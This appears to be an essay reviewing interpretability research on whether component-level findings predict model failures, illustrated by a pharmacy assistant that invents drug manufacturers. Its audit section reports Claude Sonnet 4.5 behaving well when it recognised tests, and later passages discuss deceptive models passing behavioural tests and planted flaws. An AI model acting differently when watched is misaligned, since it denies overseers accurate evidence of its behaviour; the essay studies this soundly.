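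Researchers could apply the method to invented medicines by treating the known-name features that Ferrando and colleagues found as the variable. They would copy the features' activity from the pharmacist's question into questions about aspirin. If the model then declined to answer, the features would represent whether a name is unfamiliar, and the model would probably have made up any company name it gave the pharmacist. This would work only if the model usually checks names this way, which seems less certain than the mechanism for comparing prices.

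### Signals and circuits that don't transfer

In 2025, Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether probes hold up better under shift when trained on features from sparse autoencoders, each of which seems to stand for one concept. On individual datasets, these probes sometimes beat ordinary probes trained on raw activations, but adding them to the available methods gave no consistent improvement, including when the test data differed from the training data. So a feature that people can interpret isn't necessarily a robust predictor. The H-Neuron probe for Llama 3.1 8B had a similar problem and did worse than chance on questions about invented things.

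Circuits can also fail to transfer. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) wrote 32 variants of four tasks: naming a recipient, adding numbers, continuing a repeated sequence, and remembering which object is in which box. The variants of each task differed in grammar, complexity or subject. For each variant, they found a circuit containing 5% of the model's connections, then tested it on the other variants.

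They measured faithfulness on a scale where 1 matches the whole model and 0 matches a model with every component ablated. A circuit from variant $i$ falls short on variant $j$ by

$$\Delta_{i \to j} = f(C_j, D_j) - f(C_i, D_j),$$

where $f(C, D)$ is the faithfulness of circuit $C$ on test prompts $D$. Some shortfall will occur by chance, so Rai and colleagues resampled the test prompts to estimate how much each circuit's score varied on its own variant. They counted a failure only if the shortfall was larger than this noise floor for both variants.

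The tests covered 136 pairs of variants across GPT-2 small, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. In 43 pairs, each circuit worked on the other's variant, in 86 only one did, and in 7 neither did, for a total of 100 failures in 272 tests. Transfer varied widely by task. All nine pairs for repeated sequences transferred in both directions, compared with only three of the 21 pairs for naming a recipient. Qwen's circuit for recalling the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on that question but 0.27 when the question was about the eighth object.

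The noise floor accounts for random variation in the test prompts but not in the prompts used to find the circuit. This could matter because repeated searches can return many different circuits for one behaviour. Comparing circuits found from two samples of the same variant would show how much of the failure is due to the change in wording. Some of the one-way failures may also be less serious than they look, because a circuit for three people may include everything needed for two, while the circuit for two lacks something needed for three.

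Rai and colleagues also found that a circuit can have high faithfulness because it combines several mechanisms. The circuit for addition had a faithfulness of −0.17 on the task about boxes, and the circuit for boxes scored 0.12 on addition. Yet a circuit found on an equal mixture of both tasks scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes, at least as well as the specialised circuits on their own tasks. About 98% of its connections were in at least one of those specialised circuits. A researcher who collected varied questions about invented medicines might therefore find one faithful circuit and not notice that the model handled drugs and vaccines differently. Rai and colleagues propose grouping examples by which connections matter for them before searching for circuits, and treating the groups as hypotheses to test.

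These results are a problem for counterfactual simulation, which assumes that an answer produced without the known mechanism is probably wrong. Rai and colleagues studied tasks that the models did reasonably well, so a model may still have succeeded on a variant where the circuit failed. If it did so by switching to another mechanism, counterfactual simulation would give a low score to a right answer. This can't have happened often in the settings where the method itself scored above 0.9, perhaps because it tracks a variable, which can stay in the same place even when some of the connections around it change.

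### What a certified circuit guarantees

*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different kind of instability, in which changing a few of the examples used to find a circuit changes the circuit. Its method, which works with any search algorithm, deletes each example with probability $p$, runs the search on the remaining examples, and repeats this 1,000 times. The method certifies a component as part of the circuit if it appears in more than a share $\tau$ of the resulting circuits, certifies it as excluded if it is absent from more than a share $\tau$, and leaves the rest uncertified.

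The guarantee comes from a simple argument. Suppose someone edits $r$ examples, by adding, removing or replacing them. With probability $p^r$, the random deletions remove all the edited examples, and the search can't tell the original data from the edited data. The edits can therefore change a component's share of the votes by at most $1 - p^r$. A component with a share above $\tau$ keeps its majority as long as $\tau - (1 - p^r) \geq 0.5$, which gives

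$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p} \right\rfloor.$$

With $p = 0.6$ and $\tau = 0.95$, the settings for most of the image tests, $r$ is 1, so the guarantee covers a change to one example. Deleting 90% of the examples each time would extend it to five changes, and deleting 99% would extend it to 59, but the search would then have little data. The method estimates the shares from a finite number of runs, so the guarantee holds with 99.9% confidence.

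According to the theorem as printed, the decision to include or exclude a component stays the same. This seems slightly too strong, because a component with 96% of the votes could drop to 56% after one edit. It would keep its majority, but the same rule with a 95% threshold would no longer certify it.

None of this guarantees anything about new inputs. If a researcher finds a circuit from 200 questions that all begin "Who manufactures the medicine", every random subset shares that wording, so the circuit could depend entirely on it and still be stable across subsets. Certification would show that no single question was responsible for the result, but the model could still use a different mechanism for the pharmacist's message.

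Anani and colleagues measured how well certified circuits worked on changed inputs. On a harder version of the recipient task in GPT-2 small, the certified circuit was 91% accurate, compared with 85% for an uncertified one and 79% for the whole model. This accuracy is impressive, but a circuit that gets more answers right than the model can't reproduce all of the model's failures.

The image results show this more clearly. On a set of difficult photographs, the whole model was 7% accurate and the certified circuits were 94% accurate. However, Anani and colleagues tested each circuit only on pictures of its own class, so a crocodile circuit that output "crocodile" for every picture would have scored 100%. They also cite other researchers' work that certifies a fixed circuit against small changes to its input. This is closer to a guarantee about new inputs, but so far it works only for small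 models and simple image datasets.

### Whether behaviour predicts the same failures

Observing a model without intervening on it can be enough to predict its behaviour correctly. In *Causation Does Not Imply Correlation*, Kaufmann, Li and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers to classify strings of parentheses on data that fitted more than one rule. They found that they could predict from observation alone how the models would behave on strings unlike those in training. *Inside-Out* (2026) predicts overall performance rather than single answers, using circuits in image models to estimate how well a model will do on a new, unlabelled dataset.

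*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to directly comparing behavioural and internal evidence. The study came from Anthropic's fellowship programme, and Kantamneni also worked on it. An automated investigator looked for unexpected behaviour in a model's responses, then edited the prompt to see what changed it. In one case, a Gemma model made a coding error, apparently because a function's parameter names were misleading. The investigator tested each edit on 30 responses, so others had a measured outcome to predict.

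Karvonen and colleagues then gave a second model, usually Claude Opus 4.8, the original transcript and one proposed edit, and asked how likely the edit was to change the behaviour. Some of these predictors could also make five calls to a tool that read the target model's activations. Karvonen and colleagues tested three such tools, a sparse autoencoder and two that describe activations in words. Predictors with a tool did no better than those that read only the transcript. This held for two target models and three families of predictor.

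The tools sometimes helped. In the Gemma case, one tool's output described the model as probably generating a random integer between a minimum and a maximum, which pointed to the parameter names. Other outputs were irrelevant or misleading. The outputs usually described the relevant part of the prompt and the resulting behaviour, which the predictor could already see, but almost never identified that part of the prompt as the cause.

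This is consistent with the results on counterfactual simulation, because these tools only read activations, while counterfactual simulation changes them and relies on a mechanism that researchers have already tested. The behaviours were also much more varied than the five tasks, though Karvonen and colleagues note that most were fairly simple. They conclude that causal claims based on such tools should count only as suggestive evidence. In a separate experiment, they trained two Qwen models on the measured outcomes, and the models got better at predicting how edits would change their own behaviour, even for a kind of edit they hadn't seen in training. For now, records of past behaviour may be the more practical source of predictions.

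The contest still leaves out the behavioural explanations based on training. A transcript doesn't show how often a drug's name appeared in the training text, and the confidence scores that Huang and colleagues used as a baseline don't either. A fair comparison would need a model with open training data, such as OLMo 3, and three predictors of whether it will invent a drug's maker:

- A behavioural predictor that uses how often the name appears in the training text, how common the wording of the question is, and whether similar questions in the tuning data rewarded an answer.
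- A component predictor that uses counterfactual simulation on the known-name features.
- A combined predictor that uses both.

The researchers would fit all three on English questions in one format, then test them without adjustment on new wordings, other languages and invented birds. The two accounts should make different predictions on some questions. For a real but obscure drug that the model has learned well, the training counts would predict an error, while the features might correctly indicate that the model knows the name. For a false claim about aspirin, probably only the tuning data would help much in predicting an error. If the combined predictor did no better than the behavioural one, the features could still be part of the mechanism, but measuring them would not help us predict the model's mistakes.

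## What component findings can show about reliability in general

Suppose a pharmacy chain wants an assistant that doesn't invent the makers of medicines. Its developer asks the model 1,000 questions about medicines that don't exist, and the model names a manufacturer 400 times. She turns down 20 neurons and asks again, and this time it names one only 10 times. To conclude that the assistant is now reliable, she needs five premises:

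1. The neurons mediate the failure on the questions she tested.
2. No other route through the model produces the failure.
3. The tested questions resemble those that pharmacists will ask.
4. Turning the neurons down harms nothing else.
5. The failures that remain are tolerable.

Her experiment directly tests only the first. If turning down random sets of 20 neurons leaves the count near 400, she has good evidence that the chosen neurons contribute to the failure on these questions.

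### From 20 neurons to a reliable assistant

The ten remaining inventions could come from another route or from the neurons' remaining activity. Ablating components one at a time can't settle which. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, give an example with six components whose outputs combine by XOR (the result is 1 if an odd number of them are 1). The network's answer always equals its second input, $x_2$. The first three components compute $x_2$, $x_1$ and $x_1$, and those three alone give the right answer. Removing any one of the three breaks the answer, which makes them all look necessary, but removing both copies of $x_1$ leaves it intact because they cancel each other. The network also contains a component that computes $x_1 \oplus x_2$, which can combine with one copy of $x_1$ to give $x_2$ by a separate route.

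The developer could search for prompts that still make the changed model invent a maker, in case the failure has other routes. One such prompt would show that the repair is incomplete. If she finds none, she has evidence only about the kinds of prompt she searched, and the failure might still return by another route. In Llama 3.1 8B, misalignment returned after researchers had blocked the features that first seemed responsible.

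Her test questions also all asked who makes a medicine. A pharmacist might instead ask the assistant to complete a half-finished label that reads "volor pri octacap, manufactured by". The repair may not work for that request, since circuits often fail to transfer between variants of one task.

Even a repair that works can do more harm than good. Suppose the assistant gets 10,000 questions a day, 9,900 about real medicines and 100 about medicines that don't exist. Cutting the rate of invented answers about nonexistent medicines from 40% to 1% prevents 39 false answers a day. If the same change lowers accuracy on real medicines from 95% to 94%, it adds 99 wrong answers a day.

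Those 99 answers might be tolerable if they were all "I don't know", because a pharmacist would only lose some time. But a single answer naming an invented company could lead the pharmacist to send a report of a dangerous side effect to the wrong place. Which failures are tolerable depends on who uses the answers and whether they check them, so the developer can't determine this by measuring neurons.

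### Side effects and limited reach

Developers can change a component while the model runs or edit its weights permanently. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a permanent edit in which the developer trains only the weights linked to a behaviour and freezes the rest. The edit can still change the model's other answers, because the trained weights may help produce those too.

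The attempts to repair Llama 3.1 8B during training also had side effects. The strongest penalty against misalignment made some answers incoherent, and the vector meant to prevent hallucination mainly changed how the model handled harmful requests. A developer who tested only general knowledge would have missed that change.

Edits can also fail to generalize. Joshi and colleagues cite evidence that edited models return to their old answers when a user paraphrases the question. They also report that edits don't compose, so a developer who corrects the maker of aspirin and then the maker of ibuprofen can't assume that both corrections will hold. Task vectors, the differences between a model's weights before and after training on a task, do combine well, adding up roughly linearly. The evidence on paraphrases dates from 2023, and newer methods may do better, but a developer would still need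 to test each edit on new wordings and alongside her other edits.

### One failure and every input

A component finding can show that a failure can arise in a particular way, or that a certain change reduces the failure on certain questions. One well-controlled experiment may be enough to establish either claim. No number of successful tests can prove that the failure cannot occur, because that claim covers every possible input and one counterexample would refute it.

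If the developer tries 1,000 fresh questions, drawn at random from the same source, and the assistant invents no makers, she can be 95% confident that the true rate of invention on such questions is below about 0.3%. A rate just under that limit would still produce nearly 3,000 invented makers in a million questions. She can work this out without knowing anything about neurons. Understanding the mechanism would help her more if it supported conclusions about questions she hadn't tried.

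### Proving a lower bound on accuracy

Researchers have used component findings to draw conclusions about general reliability in very small models. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained 151 transformers to pick the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each model had one layer, with one attention head and no feed-forward network, and about 8,300 weights. On average, the models were right on 99.92% of all possible sequences.

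The aim was to prove, for each model $\mathcal{M}$, a statement of the form

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[f(x, \mathcal{M}(x))\big] \geq b,$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution of inputs and $f$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A program calculates $b$ from the model's weights, and a mathematical argument shows that its result can never exceed the true accuracy. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the program as a verifier, which turns an explanation of the model into a worst-case bound on its performance.

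The simplest proof finds the model's exact accuracy by running it on all $64^4$ sequences, or about 16.8 million, but the computation required grows far too quickly with longer inputs. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) makes a similar objection to earlier research on networks that add numbers as on a clock face, because the researchers had listed every input without compressing the result into an explanation.

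To shorten the proof, Gross and colleagues first worked out how their models did the task. The attention head attends more to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each step up, and copies the numbers it attends to. They then showed that if the model is right on certain simpler sequences, it must also be right on the original. For the sequence 50, 12, 7, 30, they only need to check sequences such as 50, 12, 12, 30 and 50, 7, 7, 30, which keep the largest and last numbers and contain at most one other number. The number of cases then grows with the cube of the vocabulary size instead of the fourth power.

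Wherever their explanation left something out, the proof had to cover the worst case. An ordinary ablation might replace a component's activity with its average, but they had to use the value that would lower accuracy the most. The table gives averages over the 151 models, whose true accuracy is the same in every row.

| Method of proof | Approximate operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
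| Run every sequence | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check only the simpler sequences | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also group the much smaller numbers together | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, but take each part's worst case separately | 2 million | 34.9% |
| Group the smaller numbers, and approximate the path that bypasses the attention head | 2 million | 63.3% |
| The same, with cruder limits on the error | 2 million | 0.0003% |

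The gap between 70.2% and 34.9% comes from how the researchers combined worst cases. Suppose two parts of a model contribute to the right answer's lead over its rivals. When the last number is 8, they add 0 and 10, and when it is 9, they add 10 and 0. The lead is 10 either way. But if we take the worst value of each part separately, we can guarantee only a lead of 0, which isn't enough to prove the model is right. Gross and colleagues reduced this loss by moving the second part's average contribution for each last number into the first part before looking for the worst case. In our example, this raises the guaranteed lead from 0 to 10.

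They also found that, among proofs of similar length, more faithful explanations tended to give tighter bounds. A proof can therefore help test an explanation as well as the model.

Even a tight bound on average accuracy doesn't rule out a particular failure. A model with a guaranteed accuracy of 95.3% could still fail on every sequence that ends in 17, since those make up only 1.6% of sequences. Likewise, an assistant could answer 95% of questions about medicines correctly and still invent a maker for every nonexistent medicine it was asked about, if fewer than 5% of the questions were about nonexistent medicines.

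### Why the proofs don't scale

To write such a proof for a language model, researchers would need an exact definition of a wrong answer and a distribution of questions. The harder problem is that errors compound. When Gross and colleagues approximated several of the attention head's matrices separately, the worst-case error in their product was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the bound useless. They suspect there is often no short explanation of why such errors stay small in practice.

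*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) proposes a way to avoid writing each proof by hand. It uses a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that describes several layers with one set of features. If $\varepsilon_l$ is the limit on the error in the description of layer $l$, then

$$\varepsilon_l = K_l\,\varepsilon_{l-1} + \tau_l,$$

where $K_l$ is the most that the layer can magnify a difference in its input and $\tau_l$ is a limit on the new error at that layer. Suppose the error starts at 0.01 and each of ten layers can triple it. The limit grows to about 590, even if no layer adds any error of its own.

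The main experiments used a story-writing model with 33 million parameters. The bounds were informative for a single feed-forward layer but not for the whole model. Some of the error comes from features that act on the same neuron, so the researchers trained crosscoders with a penalty on this overlap. With the penalty, keeping only the strongest feature at each neuron in one layer preserved 63% of the performance that the full set of features recovered, compared with 10% without it. The penalty makes a proof easier, but the remaining error is too large for a useful bound on the whole model.

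Hadad and colleagues prove a narrower claim, that a circuit's outputs stay close to the full network's over a continuous range of inputs, such as all small changes to a photograph. They attach a copy of the circuit to the network and check the two with verification software. Circuits chosen by testing samples could stop matching the network after tiny changes to the input. But the guarantee covers only agreement between the circuit and the network, so both could give the same wrong answer. The guarantee is also less natural for text, because no smooth series of real questions connects one about octacap to one about aspirin.

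According to *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026), both of these approaches still work only on small models. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) limits its claims to particular circuits and a declared set of inputs. Its researchers first tried starting from discovered circuits, and when that failed, they built something they could verify.

Another option is to accept an estimate instead of a proof. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), from the Alignment Research Center, estimates the average loss of wide feed-forward networks without running them on sample inputs. The researchers hope the method will help with losses that depend on rare events, which sampling easily misses. The pharmacy would want that kind of estimate, but so far the method applies only to networks with random, untrained weights.

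### An audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5

Developers can use component evidence to find failures that ordinary tests miss. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in late 2025, describes Anthropic's pre-release audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had dropped to 0%, but the model had also become much better at recognising tests and behaved well when it recognised one. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction associated with recognising tests from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%.

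The audit showed that the original 0% was poor evidence of reliability, because the tests differed from real use in a way that affected the model's behaviour. It didn't measure how often the model misbehaves in real use. The 8% may be too low, because the steering only partly removed the awareness. It may also be too high, because steering can cause bad behaviour as a side effect, which Google DeepMind calls a core difficulty of such work. Subtracting unrelated directions of the same size would be a useful control. Even if the rate had stayed at 0%, Anthropic couldn't have concluded that the model was safe, because the direction might have captured too little of the awareness.

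### How much to expect from looking inside

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, hopes for much more. He points out that developers now learn of a jailbreak only when somebody finds one that works, and that a deceptive model could pass behavioural tests. If developers could see a model's mechanisms clearly, they might block jailbreaks systematically and set limits on the errors it could make. He expects an "MRI for AI" within 5 to 10 years, and Anthropic aims for interpretability to detect most model problems reliably by 2027.

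In one exercise that Amodei describes, a team deliberately put a flaw into a model, and several other teams found it, some with the help of interpretability tools. This is encouraging evidence that such tools can help diagnose a flaw, though the teams knew there was one to find. Concluding that a model has no flaws would require identifying many more of the concepts it contains. Amodei says researchers found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. If so, they have found about 3% at most.

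Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, used to share this hope. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, Nanda (2025) now argues that interpretability should be one layer of defence among several. He agrees that behavioural tests have deep flaws but thinks internal methods have equally serious ones. He asks how much of a model researchers would have to understand, 90% or 99.99%, before they could be sure they hadn't missed a deceptive circuit. One reader suggested running only the part they understood. That could work in principle, but according to another comment, existing explanations cover roughly 20% to 50% of even the tiny parts of models they address.

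A fallible check can still be valuable if it catches what other checks miss. Suppose tests of behaviour miss 10% of dangerous models and an internal check misses 20%. If the misses are independent, the two together miss only 2%. But if the internal check also misses every dangerous model that the behavioural tests miss, the two together still miss 10%.

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) are more pessimistic. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, they argue that the field has failed to provide insight into AI behaviour because it rests on a flawed assumption, and they doubt that complex systems reduce to their parts. If a model's answer about octacap depends on millions of small contributions that matter only in combination, any short list of neurons will leave out most of the cause. The compounding errors in compact proofs give this view some support, since they come from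 parts of the model that nobody can describe briefly. But the claim that the field has provided no insight goes too far, since repairing the gender classifier, for example, depended on people understanding what its features responded to.

Google DeepMind's team was also disappointed by attempts to reverse-engineer whole models, but concluded that researchers should measure progress on practical proxy tasks. The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, judging them largely by how accurately and sparsely they reconstructed activations, and now thinks it would have learned faster by testing what they were useful for. In the Sonnet audit, a direction from a single pair of prompts worked better than sparse autoencoders, even though the researchers understood little of the mechanism. For the pharmacy, this approach would mean first trying the simplest method, perhaps an instruction to check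 that a medicine exists, and changing neurons only if that failed.

A method can succeed on the proxy and fail at the real goal. Google DeepMind's example is a lie detector that catches only models that openly state an intention to lie. Joshi and colleagues argue that success on a proxy supports a wider conclusion only when it rules out other internal explanations that would fit the proxy results but lead to failure in use. For example, the developer's 20 neurons might respond to the words "the medicine", which appear in all her test questions. Turning those neurons down could then work on every test question and still fail on the half-finished label. Google DeepMind also recommends testing on different kinds of input, so the two positions differ less in practice than they first appear to. Joshi and colleagues add that researchers should state which explanations their evidence can't tell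 apart, which would show the developer what to vary in her tests.

If the pharmacy could randomly sample next year's questions, it could estimate the failure rate without knowing the mechanism. Since it can't, it needs some reason to expect the neurons to play the same role on new questions. How much it needs to know also depends on how it uses the finding. Joshi and colleagues suggest that sorting inputs into two classes requires only a representation that keeps the classes separable, while editing knowledge requires identifying individual elements. A probe could therefore flag doubtful company names for a pharmacist to check even if nobody had found the mechanism. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Nanda called himself a convert to probes because they are simple and work. A developer who edits the model and releases its answers unchecked needs much stronger evidence.
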